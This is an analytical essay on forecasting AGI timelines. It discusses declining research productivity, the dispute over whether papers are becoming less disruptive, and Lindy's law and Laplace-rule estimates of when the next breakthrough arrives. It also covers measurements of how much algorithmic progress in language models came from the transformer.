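AI Impacts measured how quickly technologies improved, but not how much work the improvement took. Economists have tried to measure that work, and sociologists have looked for signs that a typical new paper changes its field less than papers once did. Their results matter because optimists expect research to keep producing advances at about the recent rate, which may be possible only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

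### Research productivity

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the rate of growth divided by the effective number of researchers. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by the pay of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. This measure includes spending on laboratories and equipment as well as on researchers.

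Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law. Transistor density kept doubling on schedule for decades, but they found that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 94%, a decline that can't be seen from the chips alone.

The decline is even larger for the American economy as a whole. By their estimate, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has slowed. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

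Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has declined both across the whole economy and within companies. This is evidence against the idea that researchers keep up the overall pace by moving to new technologies when old ones run into diminishing returns, as engineers moved from steam engines to electric motors. If they did, research productivity should hold steady for the whole economy, and perhaps for companies that change their products.

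The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment from an American economic research group, questions that benchmark. Progress in the chip industry can also be measured by the number of transistors added. After 40 years of doubling every two years, the next doubling adds about a million times as many transistors to the same area as the first one did. The industry has 18 times as many researchers, so each contributes more than 50,000 times as many transistors as before. Both calculations are correct, and nobody knows which scale, if either, measures the distance to AGI.

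### What happens when effort stops growing

Economists often describe this pattern with a simple model:

rate of progress = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

*S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and less than 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, as in Merton's cases of simultaneous discovery. The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves. If *β* is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth forever.

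If *β* is above zero, every advance makes the next one harder. For the rate of progress to stay the same, S^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so effort must grow at *β*/*λ* times the rate of progress. Suppose *β* is 3, *λ* is 1 and effort grows by 6% a year. Progress then settles at 2% a year. If duplicated work lowered *λ* to 0.5, the same growth in effort would produce only 1% progress a year.

Now suppose that effort stops growing but nobody leaves the field. The technology keeps improving without limit, but each improvement makes the next one harder, so the rate of improvement falls. If it starts at 2% a year, the rate after *t* years is 2% ÷ (1 + 0.06*t*). It halves to 1% after about 17 years and falls to 0.5% after 50.

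How much this matters depends on how far away the goal is. The table below uses the same assumptions, plus one more, that effort stops growing today.

| Wait if effort keeps growing 6% a year | Wait if effort stays at today's level |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 14 years |
| 20 years | 39 years |
| 30 years | 84 years |
| 50 years | 318 years |

A freeze in research budgets would therefore make little difference to a forecast of AGI within ten years. But someone who expects AGI in 50 years is also assuming, perhaps without realising it, that research effort will grow about 20-fold by then.

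A one-off increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. If effort suddenly doubles and then goes back to growing by 6% a year, the rate of progress jumps from 2% to 4% but gradually returns to 2%. The field ends up about 12 years ahead of where it would have been. Similarly, AI systems that add to research effort would have to keep adding more of it to raise the rate of progress permanently.

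The value of *β* varies widely between fields. Chip density grew at a continuous rate of about 35% a year while research effort grew at about 7%, so *β* is roughly 0.2 if *λ* is 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 3 for the American economy. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers partly because the technology had improved so much, though each doubling made the work only slightly harder. A forecast for AI would need a value measured in AI research, since the values for chips and for the whole economy would give very different answers.

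### Papers that break with the past

Growth rates don't show whether researchers are finding new ideas or refining old ones. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) tried to tell the two apart by studying citations. Later authors should cite a paper without its sources if it replaced earlier work, and should tend to cite both if it extended that work.

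Their measure, the CD index, sorts later papers into three groups. *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. The index is:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

If six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only the references, the paper's score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. Scores run from −1, for work that entirely consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that entirely displaces it.

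James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 after five years. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 method for calculating electronic structure, which used established theorems and also won a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22. A low score therefore doesn't mean a discovery is unimportant. AGI could come from low-scoring work, and optimists would expect much of the progress towards it to come from such work.

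Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average score for patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine. Scores fell fastest in the early years, and patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

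The wording of paper titles changed too. Titles from the 1950s often contained verbs such as "produce" and "measure", while "improve" and "enhance" became more common later. The range of words used in titles also narrowed.

A common explanation for such declines is that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. Park and colleagues doubt this, because different fields would be unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at similar rates. They attribute part of the decline to how researchers use earlier work. Authors increasingly cite the same few papers, older papers and their own. If this is the cause, the decline reflects how scientists work more than how much is left to discover, and better habits might reverse some of it.

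### The dispute over missing references

The CD index gives a paper with no references the highest possible score, 1, as soon as anybody cites it, because no later paper can cite references that don't exist. If a database has lost an ordinary paper's references, that paper gets the same score.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this produced most of the decline. The original analysis included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1, but a fault in the plotting software left them out of the graphs of how scores were distributed. When Holst and colleagues removed them from the analysis, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

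They then looked up the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some. Average scores fell as these faulty entries became rarer over time. On this account, the famous curves fall mostly because databases got better at recording references.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reject the criticism in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They used the critics' database, left out every paper without references, and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Women's share of research teams rose by slightly less over the same period, measured on the same scale.

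They also found serious faults in that database, which differs from the one they had used for papers. About a fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and the critics' sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several children's books. The critics had looked up the references of 100 papers. The original database contained 48 of these papers and had recorded the references correctly for 45. The other three had not been part of the original analysis.

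This answer is good for papers but weaker for patents, because the critics took their patent sample from the same source as the original study. Park and colleagues say they deliberately included works without references, since some founding papers had nothing to cite. That is true in some famous cases, but it doesn't justify including patents whose references were missing from the database. If the critics' sample is typical, there were more than 100,000 such patents.

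The two groups also disagree about a test that shuffled citations. Holst and colleagues reassigned citations at random while keeping the number each paper made and received, and average scores fell much as they did in the real data. Park and colleagues reply that the shuffling preserves part of the index, so the two sets of scores were bound to look alike. When they removed that part from the index, the real scores declined and the shuffled ones stayed flat.

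The size of the remaining decline is more informative than its statistical significance, since even a trivial change would be significant in a sample of over 20 million papers. After adjusting for missing references and changes in citation habits, Park and colleagues put the fall for papers at 0.082. They call this large because it is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But the unadjusted scores had fallen by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so less than a quarter of either drop remains. For patents, the adjusted fall is 0.155, roughly half the original.

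The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that disruptiveness did decline, though by much less than the original graphs implied. Park and colleagues also cite nearly 100 other studies that found a decline, some of which used no citation data. The critics therefore seem to have a stronger case that the original result overstated the decline than that no decline occurred.

### The same facts on both sides

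The average disruptiveness of a field's papers can fall even if the number of breakthroughs does not. If a field publishes 100 papers a year and five are highly disruptive, the share is 5%. If it grows to 1,000 papers a year and still produces five, the share falls to 0.5%. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern, which Science Media Centre Spain (2023) summarised as innovation becoming less disruptive in proportion but not in absolute terms.

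An optimist can take this as support for steady progress. Breakthroughs have kept coming for decades, and chips improved on schedule, because societies kept paying for more research. Nothing in the data suggests that progress will soon stop as long as research effort keeps growing. If AGI requires several more advances like the recent ones, AI companies have the money to pursue them.

A pessimist can argue that if many times more researchers produce the same number of breakthroughs, the extra people have mostly been adding refinements. Spending more on AI may then produce many small improvements without bringing the missing idea any closer. Spending also can't grow faster than the economy forever, so growth in research effort must eventually slow, and progress with it.

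They disagree about how much extra research effort helps. In the economists' model, adding researchers always speeds up progress, at least for a while. A constant number of breakthroughs would suggest that, for the most original work, *λ* is close to zero, meaning that extra researchers make little difference. Park and colleagues offer two explanations. Science may only be able to absorb a fixed amount of highly disruptive work, or the number of breakthroughs may depend on what funders support and which fields are ready for one. Under the second explanation, a surge of interest in one field could still help.

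The constant count is uncertain because it covers the highest-scoring works, and the errors that Holst and colleagues found also produce high scores. If the older records contain more false breakthroughs, the true number of breakthroughs may have risen over time. That would support the optimists, though the rise would still have to be compared with the growth in effort.

### More papers and less understanding

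In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that greater output can make matters worse. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but by their reading of the evidence progress has been flat or slowing. They call this the production-progress paradox and blame a system that rewards researchers for publishing a lot. If writing papers isn't what holds science back, tools that speed up the writing won't help, and the additional papers give everyone more to read and check.

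They also worry about errors, because researchers can now use AI methods without understanding them well. Their review identified more than 600 papers affected by the resulting mistakes. Another danger is that accurate predictions may remove the pressure to find a better explanation. Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions no better than the one it replaced, so astronomers with a machine that already predicted them well would have had even less reason to adopt it.

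Other research gives this some support. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 *Nature* study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, which found that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists but narrow the range of topics scientists study. This resembles the narrowing that Park and colleagues blame for declining disruptiveness. A scientist can benefit from working where data are plentiful and tools work well, even if the field suffers when everyone works there.

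One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay thought the topic worth discussing but called the introduction and framing misleading. The essay opens with predictions by AI leaders that AI will cure cancer and achieve a century of progress in a decade. Those predictions are about far more capable systems that would do much of the research themselves. Evidence that scientists misuse today's tools is a poor guide to what such systems would do, but a better one to the years before they exist, when people would have to find any missing idea.

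The argument also applies unevenly to AI research. Developers can often find out whether a method works by training a model and testing it, so a large number of bad papers need not stop them. If Demski is right that trial and error is enough, they can make progress without much understanding. But if AGI needs a theory of intelligence, the incentives that Kapoor and Narayanan describe are a serious obstacle, because a researcher who spends ten years on a theory has little to publish in the meantime.

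### Why averages say little about a single breakthrough

Trends in chip density or economic growth are smooth because they combine thousands of improvements, and if one idea fails or comes late, others make up for it. But when a goal depends on one particular idea, nothing can make up for its absence. We may be able to estimate from a field's productivity roughly how many discoveries to expect in a decade, but not whether the one we are waiting for will be among them.

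Total effort can also be a misleading measure of how hard people are looking for a particular discovery. Physics was a large field when Szilard failed to raise the money to search for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. A thousand more physicists working on other questions would have raised total effort without necessarily bringing the discovery closer. In AI, it likewise matters how many people work on continual learning or new learning algorithms, and how many improve models that already sell.

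Averages over all of science also hide differences between fields and periods. Park and colleagues found that the fields producing the most disruptive work changed considerably over time. Their data on papers and patents end in 2010, two years before AlexNet drew researchers to deep learning, so the data exclude almost all the research the two camps disagree about. In their later reply, Park and colleagues cite studies that find disruptiveness rising in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. These findings support the optimists more than the general decline does, but AI research could produce many new ideas and still lack one that AGI requires.

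A long decline in research productivity does not rule out a sudden success. In 1986, a ceramic broke the temperature record for superconductors. Someone could not have predicted this a year earlier just by knowing exactly how much harder discoveries in physics had become.

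## Estimating the wait for the next breakthrough

Some forecasters use the dates of earlier breakthroughs to estimate when the next one will come, without knowing what it will be. Alexander uses this method in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, to estimate a one in four chance of the missing advance within three to five years. The three-year figure is for an advance as large as the transformer, which was nine years old when he wrote, and the five-year figure is for one as large as modern deep learning, which was sixteen.

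### Lindy's law

Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a while will probably last about as long again. Here, what has lasted is the period without a comparable advance. If *t₀* years have passed since the last one, the rule is:

P(wait longer than *t*) = *t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*)

For the transformer, *t₀* is 9. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for the next advance of that size is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of an advance within three years is 25%. There is also a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 81 years. For deep learning, *t₀* is 16, and the chance of an advance reaches 25% after five years and four months.

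The formula follows from assuming that we live at a random moment between two breakthroughs. Let *u* be the share of the gap that has passed, which is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the last breakthrough was *t₀* years ago, the whole gap lasts *t₀*/*u* years. More than *t* years remain only if *u* is below *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*), and the chance of that is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*).

In an earlier essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander imagines a passer-by who knows nothing about geysers and reads on a sign that one last erupted 100,000 years ago. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the passer-by had arrived in the last hour of such a long wait. If the last eruption was instead ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of another within the hour.

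"About as long again" can refer to the median wait or the average wait. Under Alexander's formula, the median is nine years, but the average is infinite because a few extremely long waits outweigh all the others. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), a paper about detecting alien technology, notes this property of such distributions. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), on the same subject, instead assumes that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to age. If the average wait for the next transformer-sized advance were nine years, the formula would become (*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*))², and the median would fall below four years.

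One reader of Alexander's essay found it strange that Lindy's law turns correct forecasts into wrong ones. Suppose a replacement for the transformer really is eight years away. After seven years, the median forecast would be 16 more years, even though only one remained. Another reader answered with the example of a video game player waiting for a rare item without knowing how rare it is. The longer the player goes without finding one, the rarer it probably is, so the player should expect to wait longer.

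Ord (2023) makes this point in general terms in *The Lindy Effect*. The effect arises even when the hazard rate (the chance per year that the event happens, if it hasn't yet) is constant but unknown, because every year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate is low.

A tutorial that shares Ord's title, *The Lindy Effect*, sets out the calculation. A forecaster begins with a range of possible rates and shifts weight towards the low ones as time passes without the event. In a simple version, somebody who at first expected a median wait of *m* years ends up with:

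P(wait longer than *t*) = (*m* + *t₀*) ÷ (*m* + *t₀* + *t*)

Alexander's rule sets *m* to zero. This is an odd starting point, because it implies that one day after the transformer appeared, there was an even chance of another advance that size by the next day. Someone who had started with a median of 20 years would now have a median of 29 and would reach a 25% chance only after about ten years. Alexander's estimate is therefore short in large part because it assumes no prior knowledge of how long large advances take.

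He recommends the rule only "in conditions of true ignorance", and says that people with a model of AI progress should use the model instead. In the earlier essay he admits that he doesn't know what the underlying distribution would mean for AI. According to Ord, experiments have confirmed the Lindy effect for some categories of things but not others. One familiar explanation is that a technology which survives its risky early years tends to stay in use. That explanation is about how long people keep an idea, and gives no direct reason to expect the same pattern in how long they take to find the next one.

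### Counting from the start of the field

An older method estimates the wait for AGI itself. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that, before any trials, every value of that chance was equally likely. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the next trial's chance of success under his rule is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

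Davidson's (2021) report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, begins by applying this rule to AGI. The field of AI dates from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 it had gone through 70 yearly trials without success. The chance that the next trial also fails is 71/72. If it does, the chance that the one after it fails is 72/73, and so on. Multiplying the first ten of these fractions gives 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

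Lindy's law with *t₀* set to 70 gives 10/80, which is almost the same. Alexander's estimate is much higher, mainly because he counts from the last large advance instead of from the beginning of the search for AGI. His estimate is a forecast for AGI only if one more advance is enough to reach it.

One reader mocked the choice of starting point by arguing that modern humans have gone 300,000 years without AGI, so we should expect to wait another 300,000. Davidson avoids this problem by counting only the years in which people were seriously trying to build it, but the starting year is still debatable. He also considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Laplace's rule would then give a 27% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

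Davidson thinks the simple calculation is far too optimistic, because Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. The rule's early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. The chance for the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

His remedy is to choose a lower "first-trial probability", the chance of success in the first year. In his preferred version, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* gives an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. For the ten years from 2026, his method gives a chance of AGI of about 1% at the low end, 3% at the central value and 6% at the high end.

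To choose the range, Davidson compares AGI with several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 past achievements of this kind, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI were typical of them, the first-trial probability would be 1/76, and the chance of achieving AGI in the next ten years would be between 6% and 7%. But like Sempere's sample of technologies, this list leaves out failures, which is a reason to choose a lower probability. Davidson considers all his arguments for the range fairly weak.

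His method does show that 70 years of failure should count only slightly against AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those years lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. Anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next ten years must therefore have another reason, such as having believed from the start that it would take centuries.

### Counting work instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people and far less computation than a year does now, so Davidson also tries defining trials by research effort. In one version, each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done on AI. In another, it is a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest systems.

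For example, suppose each 1% increase in total research counts as a trial, and the past 70 years averaged four trials a year, or 280 in all. If there are now 12 a year, the next ten years will contain 120. Laplace's rule then gives a 120/401, or 30%, chance of a breakthrough in those ten years, compared with 12% when each year counts equally. The estimated wait is shorter because the next ten years contain a larger share of the trials than of the years.

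Davidson's own estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made in 2021, show the same effect:

| What he counts | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combines these approaches using weights he chose by intuition, including a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

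Alexander makes a similar argument about effort in reply to the objection that the easiest ideas have already been found. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this, and that AI research has grown unusually fast and will soon get help from AI itself. He therefore calls the Lindy estimate a "useful upper bound" on the wait. This claim is too strong, since his own formula gives a 50% chance of waiting longer than the median, and research effort must keep growing to offset the harder ideas.

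A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed counting the people who ask when AGI will come. If their number grows exponentially, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so within the last doubling before AGI arrives, so a typical person asking should expect it soon. But somebody could have made the same argument in any earlier period of growing interest in AI.

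Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that Davidson's method models research as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, attempts that either succeed or fail with a fixed but unknown probability. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that AI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method "useless". Davidson acknowledges that research doesn't consist of independent trials, but argues that his choice of inputs affects the results far more than this assumption does. The first-trial probability is easier to interpret as a guess about the total wait, since 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years.

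A more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI has come to AGI. His method is meant for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much research was done and that AGI had not arrived. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because AI systems then were far from AGI. The method also ignores everything AI systems have learned to do since.

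### When AGI needs several breakthroughs

Alexander's calculation concerns a single missing advance. One reader pointed out that a pessimist can escape the argument by supposing that AGI is 20 to 100 new paradigms away. How much this matters is easiest to see with a constant hazard rate. Suppose transformer-sized advances arrive independently of one another, at an average of one every nine years. If *μ* is the expected number in some period, the chance of getting exactly *k* is:

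P(*k*) = *μ*^*k* × e^(−*μ*) ÷ *k*!

Over nine years *μ* is 1, and the formula is the one Price used for his apples. Adding up the chances of getting at least the required number gives:

| Advances AGI needs | Within 9 years | Within 18 years | Within 36 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 37% |

Two people who agree about how often breakthroughs happen can therefore put the chance of AGI within nine years at 63% and 8%, because the first thinks it needs one more advance and the second thinks it needs three. If it needs 20, the average wait would be 180 years. We can't tell from a list of past breakthroughs how many remain, and people who argue about which ideas are missing haven't agreed on a number.

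The chance of at least one advance is 63% here but 50% under Lindy's law, because this calculation treats the rate as known. If the rate is uncertain in the way Lindy's law assumes, the chance of at least *k* advances in *t* years is (*t* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*))^*k*. For nine years, that gives 50% for one advance, 25% for two and 12.5% for three. Uncertainty about the rate makes at least one advance in nine years less likely but at least three more likely, because if the first comes quickly, the rate is probably high and the others should come quickly too. Very long waits also become more likely. For three advances, the median wait rises from about 24 years to about 35.

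Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, their results came within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because they leave open how many steps researchers have already completed, so only one might remain. Someone with good reason to think that many steps remain should expect a longer wait than either kind of model gives.

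In his essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord responds to this kind of uncertainty by recommending that people spread their probability very broadly over the possible dates instead of favouring short or long forecasts. The calculations above support this advice, since modest changes in the assumptions move the median by decades.

### Which advances belong on the list

Alexander chose the milestones, and the results depend on his choices. If training on chains of reasoning in 2024 was as important as whatever AGI still needs, the last comparable advance came two years before he wrote, so the median wait is two years. If the transformer was a large improvement within deep learning, as Toner believes, the last paradigm change was in 2010 and the median wait is 16 years.

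Readers complained that the list leaves out backpropagation, the method most neural networks use to learn from their errors, which became widely known in the 1980s. Because Alexander traces the history of one successful technology, the list also leaves out methods such as support vector machines, which were popular in machine learning for years but didn't lead to today's language models. The next advance as large as the transformer could arrive on schedule and still not be the one required for AGI.

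Several readers also objected that 43 years passed between the multi-layer network in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 2007, Lindy's law would have put the next breakthrough 40 years away, when it was actually three years away. In 2011, it would have predicted another within a year. One reader thought 40 to 50 years was a better estimate than 16 for an advance as large as deep learning, since the last one took that long.

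Alexander replied that he wants the average time between breakthroughs but gives more weight to recent ones because conditions may have changed. A constant rate of one breakthrough every 43 years gives an 11% chance of another within five years, compared with 24% under Alexander's formula. That difference is large, but it matters less than the readers' objections suggest, because even 11% is too high to dismiss.

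The 43-year gap is a bigger problem for the calculation with several breakthroughs. At a steady rate of one every nine years, a wait at least that long would happen less than 1% of the time. Including backpropagation in 1986 would split the gap into waits of 19 and 24 years, which fit that rate better but are still long. The gaps after 2010 are seven, five and two years, so the listed advances look bunched together.

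Advances might not be independent. They might come in bunches because one makes the next easier, or because cheaper computation makes several old ideas practical at once. If AGI needs three advances and they arrive together, the wait for all three could be only a little longer than the wait for one. But if the recent bunch has ended, the next few years could resemble the 1970s more than the 2010s, and the average rate would be misleading.

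### From an idea to a working system

These methods estimate when somebody will have an idea, but an idea may take years to become a useful system. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander argues that most of those years were spent scaling up, and that AI companies could now give a promising new method enough compute for a brain-sized model almost immediately.

Readers disagreed about how much time that would save. One thought OpenAI had done a lot of research during those five years, much of it in experiments that had to be run one after another, and guessed that it would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's computers. Another pointed out that companies are designing their chips and data centres for the calculations transformers use, which a different method might not need. In contrast, a reader noted that Google was using an earlier transformer in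 its search engine before ChatGPT, so the delay before commercial use was shorter than five years.

Suppose the wait for the idea follows Alexander's formula with *t₀* set to nine. If there is no delay between the idea and a working system, the chance of a working system within nine years is 50%. A two-year delay reduces it to 44%, and a five-year delay to 31%. The time until the chance reaches 25% rises from three years to five or eight. Delays of this length matter a great deal to a forecast of AGI by 2030, but much less to one for 2050.

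A lack of funding might also delay the next breakthrough. One reader argued that language models absorb so much investment that a rival method would first have to reach the level of GPT-2 in universities. Alexander agreed that a new paradigm was more likely to come from academia, but replied that venture capitalists often fund strange ideas. Another reader named four start-ups, including LeCun's, that had each raised more than a billion dollars for approaches he believed did not centre on language models, though others doubted this was true of some of them.

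The missing idea may already exist. Multi-layer networks were over 40 years old when deep learning took off, and few people in 2017 could have known how important the transformer would become. If the idea does exist, the remaining wait is the time it takes someone to notice it and make it work.

Alexander expects a new paradigm to arrive just when language models stop improving. One reader asked why the timing should work out that way, and was told that suitable methods tend to appear once there is enough compute to run them. If so, the falling price of computation would be a better guide to the next paradigm than the number of years since the last one. The reader was not persuaded, because he thought researchers could have adopted backpropagation at least ten years earlier on the computers they already had.

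## How much of AI's own progress came from a few large ideas

Forecasts based on past breakthroughs depend on which advances the forecaster chooses to count. Advances in AI research can be judged less arbitrarily by measuring how much computation they save. If most of the savings come from hundreds of small improvements, that supports the steady-progress view, but if most come from one or two inventions, the pace of future progress may depend on finding another.

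### Measuring an idea by the computation it saves

Suppose a developer needs 100 units of computation to train a model to a certain accuracy with an old method, and 25 units with a new one. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 100 ÷ 25, or 4, so adopting it is as good as having four times as many chips. If a second improvement has a gain of 1.5 and works independently of the first, their combined gain is 4 × 1.5, or 6.

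Efficiency gains multiply, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. If one idea makes training ten times as efficient and fifty smaller ones together make it another ten times as efficient, the total gain is a factor of 100. On that scale, the single idea contributed half of the gain (log 10 ÷ log 100 = 1/2).

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate of total algorithmic progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected the size, training data and test results of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers. They then fitted a scaling law, modified so that each parameter (adjustable number) and each word of training text counted for more as the years passed. They took the rate of that increase as the rate of algorithmic progress.

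By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: roughly 5 to 14 months). At that rate, efficiency would have improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though later papers often give the period as 2012–2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation because no two models in their data differed in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so they concluded that more compute mattered more than better methods.

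They also estimated the transformer's contribution by including in the formula an advantage for transformers over other networks. The compute-equivalent gain was 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Its share of the total is log 7.2 ÷ log 22,000, or about 20%, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The interval corresponds to shares of 12% to 38%. If this is right, even an invention as celebrated as the transformer accounted for only a minor part of the improvement in methods.

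Ho and colleagues also looked for a slowdown, which they would have expected if the transformer had been the one pivotal step and later advances had been less important. They found that progress was, if anything, slightly faster after 2018 than before.

### Testing the inventions one at a time

A statistical fit to old results can't reliably say which inventions produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by experiment. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same accuracy. The modern versions gave these gains:

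- 1.87 for rescaling the signals inside the network before each processing step instead of after it;
- 1.67 for Adam, a method of adjusting the parameters, over a simpler one;
- 1.44 for a newer way of representing the order of words;
- 1.17 for a newer formula inside the network's artificial neurons;
- less than 1.05 for changing how the size of the adjustments varies during training.

The papers that introduced such improvements generally claimed larger gains than later comparisons found. The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, well short of the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the losses from reversing each change separately. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern design than in the one it was made for. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

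A few improvements of less than a factor of two each can't multiply to a factor of 22,000. The researchers next compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading language networks before 2017, by training both at a range of sizes. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can relate every word in a passage directly to the others.

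The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. In the first version of the paper, it rose from about sixfold in the smallest comparison to 26-fold with roughly thirty times as much compute. In the revised version, every tenfold increase in compute removed about 14% of the LSTM's remaining avoidable error and 19% of the transformer's. A transformer built with the older components improved almost as quickly as the modern one, so the refinements since 2017 had barely changed how much transformers gained from extra compute.

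The other change whose value depended on scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching from the first rule to the second but did not test it experimentally.

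They then added up everything they had tested, together with some estimates from other papers, to reconstruct the gain for a leading model in 2023. The first version of the paper put it at 6,930, and the revised version at 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Corrected balance of data and model size | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
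| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The transformer was a new design, but the correction came from measuring a ratio more carefully, and it still saved more compute than all the smaller improvements in the reconstruction combined. So an idea can have a large effect without being the conceptual breakthrough that pessimists are waiting for.

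### Why the transformer's share is 20% in one study and 72% in the other

The two shares differ mainly because one estimate puts the gain from the transformer at 7.2 and the other puts it at 352. They are also fractions of different totals, but that explains little of the gap. As a share of 22,000, a gain of 352 would still be 59%, and as a share of 3,360, a gain of 7.2 would be only 24%.

Most of this comes from how each study treats scale. In the formula Ho and colleagues used, the transformer cuts the avoidable error by the same percentage in models of every size. The transformer's gain therefore hardly changes with compute, rising from 6.6 for a model trained with 10^22 arithmetic operations to 7.2 for one trained with 10^25.

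Gundlach and colleagues found that avoidable error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer's error, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, so it grows with the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.39. It rises about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, and about 15-fold for the thousandfold increase that barely changes the other estimate.

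Published results alone don't show which treatment is right. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well.

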